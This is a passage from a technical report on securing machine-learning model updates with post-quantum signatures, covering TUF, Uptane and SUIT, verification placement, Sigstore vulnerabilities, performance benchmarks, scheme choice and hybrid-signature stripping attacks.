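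If old keys alone can meet a role's threshold, adding new keys does not give it the protection of a hybrid signature. Suppose the root role has two Ed25519 keys, two ML-DSA keys and a threshold of two. An attacker who can break Ed25519 can meet the threshold without forging an ML-DSA signature. If the threshold were three, the attacker would also need at least one ML-DSA signature.

### Uptane for vehicles

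Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), and a bad combination of genuine files can be as dangerous as a malicious file. Uptane's threat model covers attackers whose goals range from reading updates to controlling the vehicle.

Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository lists every approved file, and its main keys can stay offline. The director repository chooses which files each car should install, so it needs keys that sign automatically. The car's main unit, the primary, downloads metadata from both repositories and accepts a file only if they agree. An attacker who breaks into the director can pick among approved files but cannot add a harmful one. The image repository can also list the hardware each file is for, so the attacker cannot send a car a pedestrian-detection model trained for a different camera.

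ECUs with little computing power may check only the director's signature and rely on the primary ECU for the rest. An attacker who has the director's key and controls the primary could then send these ECUs a harmful file. An ECU powerful enough to run a pedestrian-detection model can do the full check itself, and the carmaker should require it to.

Uptane does not yet appear to have its own post-quantum profile. Its metadata resembles TUF's, so a carmaker could adopt Skogman's scheme, but every supplier whose ECUs verify updates would have to support it.

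### SUIT for small devices

Microcontrollers, the simple chips in products such as doorbells and sensors, may have too little memory for several layers of metadata. Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021) give 64 kilobytes of working memory and 500 kilobytes of storage as common limits in *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*. The IETF's SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) format puts everything such a device needs into one signed manifest.

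The manifest contains short commands as well as digests. The current draft of *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines commands to check the device's vendor and class, fetch a file, compare its digest, copy it and run it. For a doorbell that recognises people, a manifest could include commands to confirm that the device is the right model of doorbell, download the new weights to whichever of two slots is free, and verify them.

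SUIT uses a sequence number to block rollbacks. The device must choose the newest valid manifest, though it may return to the previous one if the newest fails. Moran and colleagues add that this may not work for every system, and secure areas of a processor may need a fresh installation instead. Manifests can include a time limit, but SUIT has no equivalent of TUF's separate timestamp role, so the publisher must provide its own protection against freeze attacks.

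SUIT is ahead of the other two in post-quantum support. *Cryptographic Algorithms for Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Moran, Rønningstad and Tsukamoto, 2025) requires the tools that create manifests to support LMS and recommends it for devices. A publisher that signs with LMS has to manage its counter. The document has no profile for ML-DSA, but *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE) and CBOR Object Signing* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) has since standardised how to store ML-DSA signatures in COSE, the signature format SUIT uses.

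A SUIT manifest can carry several signatures over the same digest, each made with a different algorithm, so devices can move to post-quantum schemes gradually. An old device can check the P-256 signature while a new one requires ML-DSA.

### Where to put the check

An operator can verify a model at several points between the download and the first answer it gives:

| Place | What a check there catches | What it misses |
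|---|---|---|
| Download | Files altered on a registry or mirror | Later changes on disk, and models that arrive by another route |
| Cluster admission | Unsigned or wrongly signed models that any team tries to run | Changes made after admission |
| Load | Changes on disk | An altered loader or operating system that skips the check |
| Boot chain | An altered operating system or verifier | Flaws in genuine software, and changes in memory |

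A cluster is a group of servers that run programs together. Its admission controller decides which programs may start, so a check there applies to everyone who uses the cluster, including a team that forgot to verify its download. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built such a check with Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules in Kubernetes clusters. The cluster accepts a model only if it comes from an internal registry and has the operator's signature, a signed list of its components and an approved licence.

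Mikhalev tests the rules every day with seven small programs. The cluster must admit one and refuse the other six, including one with an unsigned model and one signed with an untrusted key. In one case, the cluster refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key because its licence was not on the approved list. The operator can add other rules in the same way, such as a minimum version.

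In a hardware-rooted boot chain, the first program that runs is fixed in the chip, along with a public key or its digest. Each program verifies the next before starting it, up to the operating system and the program that loads the model. If an intruder replaces the model loader with one that accepts any model, verification fails and the device does not start it.

If an operator can check the signature only once, the best time is when the model loads, because an earlier check leaves more time for someone to change the files afterward. Checking at download as well saves time, since the operator can find a bad copy before sending it to hundreds of servers. A car or camera also needs its boot chain checked, because strangers can get hold of the device and replace its software.

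Checking the signature at every stage can strain a small device. Moran and colleagues allow the program that starts the device to verify the signature once and then add a short code calculated with its own secret key. At later starts, the program checks only this code, which takes less energy than verifying the signature. The device must protect the key, because anyone who obtains it can approve a false manifest.

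### The gap between checking and using

Even a check at load can miss tampering. Suppose the verifier hashes a model's 132 shards one after another, and the loader then opens the same files. An intruder who can write to the disk could change the first shard while the verifier is still hashing the others. The digest would match the original files, but the model would run with different weights. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

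Large models can make the gap much longer. Many loaders map the weights file instead of copying it all into memory, so the operating system reads each part from disk when the model first uses it. The operating system may also discard a part to free memory and read it again hours after the check.

The simplest remedy is to read the weights into memory once, hash that copy and run the model from it. If the model is too large for this, the operator can make the files read-only before hashing them and run the loader under an account that cannot make them writable again. Linux's fs-verity feature builds a Merkle tree over a read-only file and checks each block as the system reads it from disk. The verifier then only has to compare the file's root digest with a signed one.

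An intruder could change a manifest after the publisher approves it but before the hardware device signs it, so SUIT requires the signer to recompute the manifest's digest just before signing.

### Two flaws in Sigstore

Two failures in 2026 show how a verifier can accept a bad file even when no one has broken the cryptography. The first was in Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and verifying software. When Cosign checks a record from the transparency log, it should confirm that the log issued the record and that the record contains the same digest, signature and public key as the file being verified. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes how an attacker could use a specially made bundle to get around the second check, making Cosign accept a genuine record that didn't match the file.

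The log is supposed to expose an employee who signs a backdoored model for one customer. With the flawed Cosign, the employee could attach the log record of an unrelated release to the backdoored model. The customer's check would succeed, and the company would find nothing suspicious in the log.

Debian rates the flaw as minor, presumably because the attacker must already control someone's signing key or identity, but the log exists for exactly that situation. Sigstore fixed the flaw in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4.

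The second flaw involved Ed25519. A signature in this scheme consists of a point R on the curve and a number s. The verifier accepts it if

sB = R + hA,

where B is a fixed point, A is the signer's public key, and h is a hash of R, A and the message. The message affects the equation only through h.

Every elliptic curve has an identity point, which behaves like zero, so multiplying it by any number gives the identity again and adding it to another point changes nothing. If A is the identity, hA disappears and the equation becomes sB = R. An attacker can satisfy this by setting s to 0 and R to the identity, which produces one fixed 64-byte signature that is valid for every message.

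Sigstore's software should have rejected the identity as a public key but did not. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that this flaw, combined with the way Sigstore handles timestamps, turned one stolen login token into lasting access:

1. The attacker uses the token to get a certificate that links the victim's name to the identity point. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
2. During those ten minutes, the attacker gets a signed timestamp for the fixed signature.
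3. Months later, the attacker attaches the certificate, signature and timestamp to a new file. The timestamp covers the signature rather than the file, and the signature never changes, so the old timestamp still fits.

A thief who stole a model publisher's token once could have signed backdoored updates indefinitely. Chainguard, a software security company, used its own AI testing tool to find the problem and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's developers released fixes for Go, Rust and Python the same day. Chainguard notes that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was a vulnerability by itself, so tools that test one program at a time would miss the problem.

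Switching to ML-DSA would have prevented the Ed25519 attack, because ML-DSA uses a different equation, but it would have made no difference to the Cosign flaw. ML-DSA also needs new verification code, and a programmer can forget one of its checks, such as the limit on the size of z.

Other Sigstore libraries mishandled time. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-54787*, the Go library could accept new signatures made with certain expired keys. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48816*, the JavaScript library could rely on a signing time chosen by the attacker. Ordinary use would reveal none of these flaws, because genuine updates still passed. Operators therefore need to test their verifiers with updates that should fail, as Mikhalev does. For a model, the tests should include an old version, expired metadata, an unrelated log record and an adapter for the wrong base model.

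### Faults that skip the check

A verifier holds only public keys, so an attacker who reads its memory or measures its power use learns nothing that helps to forge a signature. However, an attacker with physical access may be able to make the device ignore the result of verification. The device should stop if the signature is invalid, but a brief drop in voltage at the right moment can make the processor skip the instruction to stop and install an unsigned model. Moran and colleagues include faults that bypass code among the methods available to modern attackers.

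A post-quantum signature doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker doesn't have to forge one. Designers can make the attack harder by running the check twice with a random delay in between, so that the attacker has to time two faults correctly. They can also store the result as a long pattern of bits instead of a single bit, so that one flipped bit cannot turn "invalid" into "valid". Some chips have sensors that detect sudden voltage changes and restart the device.

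The attacker usually has to work on each device separately, so fault attacks threaten a car or a camera more than a server in a locked building, and they do far less damage than a stolen signing key. But an attacker who gets unsigned code running on one car can study its software for weaknesses to exploit remotely in other cars.

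## What does checking a signature cost?

An operator may check a model at download and again at every load. Each time, the verifier has to read and hash the files and verify the signature over the manifest. It also has to receive and store the signature and the public key. Hashing takes the same time whichever signature scheme the publisher uses, and for a large model it takes so much longer than everything else that the choice of scheme makes no practical difference to the total time. But a small device may be unable to use a scheme if its signatures are too large or verifying them takes too much memory.

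### How long one verification takes

On servers and phones, verifying a signature takes less than a millisecond. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives times for x86-64 processors, used in most servers, and ARM64 processors, used in most phones. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) covers one of the simplest microcontrollers on sale. The table also includes figures for P-256 on a laptop, from *PQ-FLCom* (Castiglione, Loia and colleagues, 2026), and for a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, from Banegas and colleagues. All times are in milliseconds.

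| Processor | P-256 | ML-DSA-44 | SLH-DSA-128s | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.51 | – |
| ARM64 | – | 0.041 | 0.41 | – |
| Cortex-M4, 64 MHz | 313 | 53 | about 120 (estimate) | 123 |
| Cortex-M0+, 125 MHz | – | 44 | – | – |

The estimate for SLH-DSA comes from its hash counts. Signing with SLH-DSA-128s takes about 2.19 million hashes and, on a Cortex-M4, 7.66 billion processor cycles, or about 3,500 cycles per hash. Verification takes 2,214 hashes, so it should need about 7.7 million cycles, or 0.12 seconds on a 64 MHz chip. The same method gives 0.48 milliseconds on the x86-64 processor, close to the measured 0.51.

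Measurements differ on whether ML-DSA is faster or slower to verify than P-256. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* finds ML-DSA faster on x86-64. Castiglione and colleagues found that ML-DSA-87, the largest version, took 0.94 milliseconds, about twelve times as long as P-256. The first study reports only 0.042 milliseconds for ML-DSA-87, so most of the difference must come from the software and the machine. Castiglione and colleagues called the algorithm from Python, which adds some delay, and may have used a less optimised build.

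The choice of software can matter even more on a microcontroller. Banegas and colleagues tested two Ed25519 libraries on the same Cortex-M4, and one verified a signature in 40 milliseconds while the other took 1,953 milliseconds.

The table's LMS time is for an unusually large signature, and LMS can be much faster. In wolfSSL's *LMS versus XMSS versus SLH-DSA Performance Data*, LMS verifies much faster than the other two hash-based schemes and faster than elliptic-curve signatures. wolfSSL sells a cryptography library that includes all of these schemes.

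Signing is slower, but the publisher does it only once per release. On x86-64, SLH-DSA-128s takes 476 milliseconds to sign, compared with 0.061 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44. A simple LMS implementation takes about half a second because it rebuilds its tree of 1,024 keys for every signature. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls slow signing a big challenge for using SLH-DSA in real-time applications, but releasing a model is not a real-time application.

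### Example: a 140-gigabyte model

In a mailing-list discussion of SPHINCS+, a developer named Niels reported that SHA-256 ran at 1,140 megabytes per second on one machine, using the processor's built-in SHA-256 instructions. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at that speed takes about 123 seconds (140,000 / 1,140).

Several cores can share the work. Sigstore timed an early version of its model-signing tool on Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte language model. With 48 virtual processors hashing separate shards, verification took 1.8 seconds, or 7.8 gigabytes per second. On a machine with two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory, it took just over two minutes. Sigstore ran each test once. The table scales these results to 140 gigabytes.

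| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Hashing with 48 virtual processors | 18 seconds |
| Hashing on one fast core | 2 minutes 3 seconds |
| Hashing on the small machine | 20 minutes 30 seconds |
| One ML-DSA-44 verification | 0.00002 seconds |
| One SLH-DSA-128s verification | 0.0005 seconds |

Checking an SLH-DSA signature takes half a millisecond longer than checking an ML-DSA signature. That is about 0.003% of the time the large machine, which hashes fastest, needs to hash the model's 140,000 megabytes. The SLH-DSA signature adds one byte for every 18 million bytes of weights.

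The choice of hash function matters far more. On Niels's machine, SHA3-256 ran at only 190 megabytes per second, which would raise the time on one core from two minutes to more than twelve. A publisher worried about the speed of post-quantum signatures should therefore first check which hash function its tools use.

Small models have a different bottleneck. In Sigstore's test, verifying an eight-kilobyte file took 0.6 seconds. Hashing so little data takes almost no time, so nearly all of the 0.6 seconds must have gone on starting the program and other fixed steps. One SLH-DSA verification takes less than a thousandth as long.

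### Reading the files twice

The hashing times above don't include a second disk read, which can take just as long. If an operator runs the verification tool and then starts the model, the server reads all 140 gigabytes from disk once to hash them and again to load them. The operating system can avoid the second read by keeping the files in memory, but only if it has 140 gigabytes to spare.

Sigstore's results probably show this effect. Its large machine had 200 gigabytes of memory, so the 14-gigabyte model could stay in memory after the download, and the 1.8 seconds may include no disk reading. The small machine had too little memory to hold the model. Spreading the shards over its two processors made no difference, which suggests that disk reading limited its speed.

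Suppose a server's disk delivers two gigabytes per second, so that loading the 140-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds. One core hashes more slowly than this disk reads, while the 48 virtual processors hash faster. If nothing stays in memory between the two reads, the server is ready after the following times:

| Method | Time until the model can start |
|---|---|
| No check | 70 seconds |
| Hash on one core, then load | 193 seconds |
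| Hash in parallel shards, then load | 140 seconds |
| Hash on one core while loading | 123 seconds |
| Hash in parallel shards while loading | 70 seconds |

When hashing while loading, the loader passes each part of the file to the hash function as it arrives and keeps the same copy for the model. With enough cores, the check adds almost no waiting time. Using the same copy also prevents anyone from changing the files between the check and their use. The loader must not let the model answer until every digest has matched. The hashing code has to be part of the loader, so the operator can't just run a separate tool beforehand.

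The check also adds almost no time to a download if the program hashes the data while saving it to disk. A connection of one gigabit per second takes almost 19 minutes to deliver 140 gigabytes, and one core can hash the data about nine times as fast as it arrives.

Verifying each block when it is first read, as Linux's fs-verity does, lets a program start before the system has checked the whole file. With a 32-byte digest for every 4,096-byte block, the tree of digests for this model takes about 1.1 gigabytes. The method saves little time for an ordinary language model, because the model uses all its weights for every word and so needs every block checked before its first answer. It suits a collection of adapters better, since a server may need only a few of them on a given day. If a block doesn't match its digest, the read fails while the model is running, so the operator has to plan for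 the service stopping halfway through an answer.

These delays matter most to operators that start servers often. A service that adds servers whenever demand rises would make its customers wait two minutes each time. The delay matters little for a server that runs for a month.

### Updates for low-power devices

In 2021, before NIST had chosen its standards, Banegas and colleagues tested what post-quantum signatures would cost on cheap microcontrollers. They used RIOT, an operating system for small devices that supports SUIT updates, and compared Ed25519 and P-256 with LMS, Dilithium and Falcon, another lattice scheme that NIST later selected. They ran the schemes on three boards:

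- a Nordic board with a Cortex-M4 processor, 256 kilobytes of working memory and one megabyte of flash storage
- an ESP32 board with 520 kilobytes of working memory
- a Longan Nano board with a RISC-V processor, 32 kilobytes of working memory and 128 kilobytes of flash.

The table gives the results for the Nordic board. "Flash" is the storage the scheme's code takes up, and "memory" is the stack, the working memory the code needs during verification.

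| Scheme | Signature | Flash | Memory | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 bytes | 6.5 KB | 1.0 KB | 313 ms |
| Ed25519, faster library | 64 bytes | 13.9 KB | 1.9 KB | 40 ms |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 57.6 KB | 4.7 KB | 15 ms |
| Dilithium | 2,420 bytes | 11.7 KB | 36.1 KB | 53 ms |
| Dilithium, stored matrix | 2,420 bytes | 26.7 KB | 19.5 KB | 23 ms |
| LMS | 4,756 bytes | 12.9 KB | 1.6 KB | 123 ms |

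All three post-quantum schemes verified signatures faster than P-256. But the better Ed25519 library was faster than both LMS and the ordinary version of Dilithium, so Banegas and colleagues go too far in concluding that post-quantum schemes are faster than older ones in general.

Memory was the harder limit. Ordinary Dilithium needed 36 kilobytes to verify a signature, so it could not run on the Longan Nano, which has 32. The researchers instead calculated the matrix A in advance and stored it in flash, so the device didn't have to regenerate it from the seed in the public key. Verification on that board then took 17 milliseconds and just under 20 kilobytes of memory. But the device can check signatures from only one key, and replacing that key means replacing the stored matrix too.

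The LMS signature in this test is about three times as large as the 1,500-byte version described earlier. Its size matches a design with two stacked trees of 32 keys each, in which every signature contains two one-time signatures. A single tree of 1,024 keys can sign as many updates and needs only one per signature. Shorter 24-byte values save more space.

The researchers then estimated how much each scheme would add to the download for a complete update of roughly 50 kilobytes. If the verification code was already on the device, Falcon added about 1%, Dilithium 4% and LMS 9%. If the update also had to deliver the code, Falcon more than doubled the download, while Dilithium added 34% and LMS 43%. For small updates, they preferred Falcon when the code was already on the device and LMS when it had to be delivered. For updates of around 250 kilobytes, they found that the size of the update mattered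 more than the differences between the schemes.

They also recommended SHA3-256 for hashing the update, because the lattice schemes already use the same family of hash functions and a device can save storage by sharing the code. SHA-256 is a better fit for a server with built-in instructions for it. Even on the Cortex-M4, the fast version of SHA3-256 takes 11.5 kilobytes of flash, compared with one kilobyte for SHA-256.

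The newer Cortex-M0+ study ran all three sizes of ML-DSA, a lattice signature scheme, on the RP2040, a smaller chip with a simpler processor than the Cortex-M4. Verification took 44 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44, 72 for ML-DSA-65 and 120 for ML-DSA-87. These times varied by about 0.1% or less between runs, so designers can plan for them when a device must start within a fixed time.

Programmers have also reduced the memory that ML-DSA needs. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* lists a slower version for the Cortex-M4 that signs with ML-DSA-65 in 6.5 kilobytes of working memory. Verification uses much of the same arithmetic, so a verifier written this way should need a similar amount. The program measured in 2021 used 36 kilobytes, but the scheme doesn't require that much.

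RIOT-ML is a version of RIOT for machine learning on such devices. *TinyML Security* (2024) reports that RIOT-ML's network software, SUIT support and cryptographic libraries take about 55 kilobytes of storage in total. On a chip with 500 kilobytes, that leaves most of the space for the model and the rest of the program.

### Example: a 200-kilobyte model

Suppose a doorbell has a 64 MHz Cortex-M4 processor, 64 kilobytes of working memory, and a 200-kilobyte model that recognises people. It receives updates over a low-power radio. Banegas and colleagues say that sending 50 kilobytes over such a radio normally takes 30 to 60 seconds, so sending the model alone takes two to four minutes.

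The table compares one signature of each kind. The LMS column uses the 1,500-byte version, and its verification time is scaled down from the 2021 measurement. The memory figure for SLH-DSA was measured during signing, but verification should need about the same amount.

| | P-256 | ML-DSA-44 | SLH-DSA-128s | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 1,500 bytes |
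| Share of the download | 0.03% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Extra radio time | under 0.1 s | 1.5–2.9 s | 4.7–9.4 s | 0.9–1.8 s |
| Working memory | 1 KB | 36 KB, or 20 KB with a stored matrix | about 2.5 KB | 1.6 KB |
| Time to verify | 0.31 s | 0.05 s | about 0.12 s | about 0.05 s |

The doorbell also has to hash the model. SHA-256 would process its 200 kilobytes in 3,125 blocks of 64 bytes. At 3,500 cycles per block, hashing takes about 0.17 seconds, which is similar to the verification time here. Both are short compared with the download, which takes several minutes.

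SLH-DSA has the largest signature but needs little working memory. The doorbell would have to store the 7,856-byte signature while checking it, for example in flash. ML-DSA-44 has a smaller signature, but the 2021 program would use more than half of the doorbell's working memory.

The operating system and the model need that memory too. The doorbell could pause the model and use its memory to check the signature, but it would briefly be unable to recognise anyone. A device that cannot pause its model needs a low-memory version of ML-DSA or one of the hash-based schemes. *TinyML Security* says it is still an open question how well models and security software can share memory on such small devices.

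A signature takes up a larger share of a smaller update. If the publisher sends a five-kilobyte change to the model's configuration, an ML-DSA-44 signature makes up a third of the download and an SLH-DSA-128s signature about 60%. Combining several small changes into one signed update would reduce this share, though an urgent repair may have to be sent alone.

### Signatures in federated learning

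In *Enhancing Quantum Security over Federated Learning via Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Li, Chen and Liu (2024) compared the post-quantum signatures Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ on model updates in federated learning with ten participants. They trained the image model ResNet-18, the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70M, and a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Training was fastest with Dilithium and slowest with SPHINCS+ in all three cases. The gap was clear for the digit network but mattered much less for the other two, whose training took hundreds or thousands of seconds. The signatures did not affect how well the models learned. Li and colleagues ran everything on one GPU, so they did not measure the time to send the signatures. That time would have made little difference for Pythia-70M, whose weights take 280 megabytes at 32 bits each, compared with less than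 eight kilobytes for the smallest SPHINCS+ signature.

In later experiments, the signature algorithm itself also took little time. In *PQS-BFL*, Commey and Crosby (2025) signed updates with ML-DSA-65 in systems of 3, 10 and 30 participants, using models for handwritten digits, house numbers and human movement. Signing took 0.65 milliseconds on average and verification 0.53. At that speed, checking 30 updates takes about 16 milliseconds per round. Their system also records updates on a blockchain, but they simulated it, so its transaction times are weaker evidence than the signature timings.

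*Enhancing Data Security in Federated Learning with Dilithium* reports a larger overhead. Total processing time rose 20%, from 10.24 seconds without signatures to 12.32 seconds with Dilithium. The paper's own system also signed its updates and took only 6.89 seconds, but it selected participants more efficiently and trained in parallel on GPUs. It would presumably be even faster without signatures.

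Castiglione and colleagues timed the steps of checking a signed model update separately. Checking one update took 4.79 seconds on average, but the ML-DSA verification alone took 0.94 milliseconds, about one five-thousandth of that. They trained ResNet-18 with ten participants, five of whom took part in each round, and signed the updates with ML-DSA-87, but the timings came from a run with a single participant.

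Castiglione and colleagues attribute the rest to converting the model into a string of bytes and hashing it, but those steps don't fully explain it. The participant has to do both to the same model before signing, and finished the whole signing step in 0.09 seconds. Less efficient code on the server probably caused most of the delay, and better code could remove it.

They also calculated how long the signatures take to send. With ten participants, the signatures add 49.5 kilobytes per round, including the server's signature on the combined model. Sending them over a connection of 0.1 megabits per second takes four seconds. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, or 45 megabytes at 32 bits each, so sending one copy of the model over the same connection would take an hour.

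In return, the signatures stopped an attack in a larger test with the image model ResNet-50. An attacker intercepted 30% of the updates, reversed their signs and multiplied them by five. Without signatures, the final model classified 0.31% of images correctly, no better than guessing among 200 categories. With signatures, the server rejected the altered updates and accuracy reached 74.65%. The attacker had no participant's private key, but a malicious participant could still have signed a harmful update.

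The number of participants matters most for the server. In *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security*, Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2025) tested a system called Beskar with 200 to 1,000 participants. Beskar speeds up Dilithium signing by 30% by doing part of the work in advance. The signer can choose the random vector y and calculate w = Ay before the update is ready, then finish the signature afterwards.

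Precomputation carries a risk because the signer must never use the same y for two messages. A device that stores its values of y in advance must delete each one after use, and restoring an old backup could bring back a used value, as it can with an LMS key.

Precomputation also barely helps the server, which mostly verifies signatures. With 1,000 participants, the server's computing time per round fell only from 417 to 377 milliseconds. Participants' time fell from 134 to 2 milliseconds, but most of this came from a separate improvement, calculating in advance the random masks that hide each update from the server. The 30% figure is therefore the one to use for signatures.

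Some participants in federated learning are small devices that must sign as well as verify. According to *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, a Cortex-M4 signs with ML-DSA-44 in 23 to 72 milliseconds, depending on how much memory the program may use. SLH-DSA-128s takes 46 seconds, and simple LMS software takes between 23 seconds and three minutes.

Signing also uses energy. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) compared signing on several generations of the Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. ML-DSA-44 used 19% to 24% more energy than elliptic-curve signatures on 32-bit devices, but only 1.3% more on the newer Pi 4. SLH-DSA used so much more energy that its results needed a logarithmic scale.

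These measurements don't directly apply to a company that releases a finished model. In the largest tests by Castiglione and colleagues, 100 participants trained over 200 rounds, which could require 20,000 signatures from participants alone. A publisher signs a release once, on a machine of its choice, and each customer verifies one signature. Slow signing is a serious problem for a sensor that reports every round, but it takes the publisher less than a second per release.

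The models in these experiments were also hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a 140-gigabyte model. None of the experiments measured how long it takes to read and hash a model that large, which accounts for most of the time spent checking a big release. The best direct evidence on reading and hashing time is still Sigstore's single run on a 14-gigabyte model, which used today's elliptic-curve signatures. Replacing them with ML-DSA would not change the hashing time.

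## Which scheme should be used, and how can it be changed later?

ML-DSA-87 suits most keys that sign model updates. The main exception is a key that a device must trust for many years and cannot replace. A hash-based scheme is safer for that kind of key. Some customers have rules that narrow the choice, and the NSA's are among the strictest.

### What the NSA permits

The NSA's approved list, CNSA 2.0, binds only US national security systems and their suppliers. These systems include weapon systems, GPS and classified networks, according to Stern (2026) in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*. The last row of the table comes from the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). The LMS column uses the 1,500-byte version with 24-byte values, the length the NSA prefers.

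| | ML-DSA-87 | SLH-DSA-128s | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security relies on | Lattices and a hash function | A hash function | A hash function |
| Signature | 4,627 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 1,500 bytes |
| Burden on the signer | Protecting the key | Protecting the key, and up to half a second per signature | Protecting the key, and never repeating a counter value |
| NIST standard | FIPS 204 | FIPS 205 | SP 800-208 |
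| CNSA 2.0 | Any signature | Not permitted | Software and firmware only |

XMSS has the same status as LMS. In December 2026, Valsorda still described ML-DSA as the only general-purpose signature on the list.

The NSA's ban on SLH-DSA is not evidence that the scheme is weak. The agency gives no security reason for the ban and says adding algorithms generally makes it harder for products to work together. Some readers had taken the ban as news about SLH-DSA's security, so a participant in the forum discussion *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* asked the agency to explain that it keeps its list of approved algorithms short on purpose.

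The NSA also does not allow the smaller versions of ML-DSA, its pre-hashed mode, or the versions of LMS and XMSS that stack several trees. It requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing, so a manifest of SHA-256 digests would not comply even if signed with ML-DSA-87. The NSA does not say whether model weights count as software, but a publisher can avoid the question by using ML-DSA-87, which the agency permits for every kind of signature.

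### A trust root built into a chip

Suppose the carmaker from the earlier example builds a public key into a chip that must work until 2041. The matching private key, called the root key, should sign only the carmaker's release keys, which then sign the updates. If the carmaker replaces its release key once a year, the root key is used for about fifteen signatures. Signing speed therefore hardly matters, but a break in its signature scheme would be very hard to repair.

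With ML-DSA-87, the carmaker would be relying on lattices for fifteen years, and researchers may improve Anthropic's quantum algorithm in that time. If someone broke ML-DSA in 2036, every car would be open to forged updates for five years. The NSA considers ML-DSA appropriate for long-term use, but it published that judgement two years before Anthropic's result.

SLH-DSA avoids this risk, and its 32-byte public key takes up little space in a chip. LMS relies on equally conservative assumptions and has smaller signatures, but the carmaker would have to protect a counter for fifteen years. CNSA 2.0 rules out stacked trees, so the carmaker would also need a second LMS key in the chip as a backup.

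SLH-DSA is therefore the better choice for this key unless a customer requires CNSA 2.0, in which case LMS is better. The NSA prefers LMS or XMSS for firmware, partly because cryptographers have studied hash-based signatures for so long. Its other main reason, which has since weakened, was that officially tested LMS and XMSS products were already available, while tested ML-DSA products were not yet widely available.

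### A publisher's release key

A company that releases a language model once a month has more freedom, because its customers' servers can install a new public key. The scheme only has to stay secure until the last customer replaces the key.

ML-DSA-87 suits model updates well because it meets the NSA's rules and more tools support ML-DSA than SLH-DSA. CIRG, the group of cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's algorithm, advises users of the lattice standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Moving from ML-DSA-44 to ML-DSA-87 adds 2,207 bytes to the signature, which is negligible for a 140-gigabyte model.

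A publisher that distrusts lattices could use SLH-DSA instead with little added size or time, as long as its customers have software to check the signatures and don't need to comply with CNSA 2.0. LMS makes sense only if some customers run the model on chips with very little memory.

### A frequently used build key

An automated pipeline may sign every adapter, configuration file and test build, often on several servers at once. LMS is the worst choice here because the servers would have to share one counter. The NSA suggests ML-DSA for distributed signing systems and for publishers that need more signatures than a single LMS or XMSS key can reasonably make.

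SLH-DSA would also work, since 50 signatures a day at half a second each take 25 seconds of computing time. Its larger signatures are a drawback if the pipeline also records each one in a transparency log.

A build key is easier to steal than the other two because it sits on a server connected to the network. The publisher should limit what a thief could do with it by having customers' devices reject signatures made with the build key. After testing a build, the publisher can sign the final manifest with the release key. The publisher can then replace the build key every few weeks without changing anything on the customers' side. Outside national security systems, a smaller version of ML-DSA is enough for the build key.

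### Requiring two signatures

A publisher can also create a hybrid signature by signing the same manifest with both a classical scheme and a post-quantum one. The verifier accepts the update only if both signatures are valid. A forger then has to break both schemes, so the combination is at least as strong as the stronger one.

To see why, suppose a program could forge a hybrid of P-256 and ML-DSA. An attacker could generate a P-256 key pair, add P-256 signatures to a company's ML-DSA signatures, and run the program on the result. The forgery would include a valid ML-DSA signature on a manifest the company never signed, so the program can exist only if ML-DSA is forgeable. By the same argument with the schemes swapped, P-256 must be forgeable too.

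Requiring both signatures is not much stronger than requiring only the stronger one, because an attacker can break the two schemes one at a time. If breaking P-256 cost $1 million and breaking ML-DSA cost $1 billion, breaking both would cost $1.001 billion. If the verifier accepted either signature, the attack would cost only $1 million.

| Schemes the attacker can break | Verifier requires both | Verifier accepts either |
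|---|---|---|
| Neither | Forgery fails | Forgery fails |
| P-256 only | Forgery fails | Forgery succeeds |
| ML-DSA only | Forgery fails | Forgery succeeds |
| Both | Forgery succeeds | Forgery succeeds |

### The stripping attack

During a transition, a verifier may receive old bundles with one signature and new bundles with two. A tempting rule is to check both signatures if the bundle contains both, and to rely on P-256 if it does not. An attacker who has calculated the P-256 private key can get around this rule:

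1. The attacker changes the weights and writes a new manifest with their digests.
2. The attacker signs the manifest with the P-256 key.
3. The attacker leaves out the ML-DSA signature.
4. The verifier treats the bundle as an old one, checks the P-256 signature and installs the backdoored model.

The verifier's own settings must require an ML-DSA signature on every bundle. Otherwise an attacker can leave that signature out, and the publisher's use of ML-DSA gives no protection, however many customers have the software to check it. Stating in the manifest that two signatures are required would not help, because the attacker writes the manifest.

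The NSA wants systems to prefer the algorithms in CNSA 2.0 at first, and to accept only those algorithms once products mature. A verifier that prefers ML-DSA but doesn't require it is still open to stripping, in which an attacker removes the ML-DSA signature and leaves only the older one for the verifier to accept.

### Are hybrids worth the complexity?

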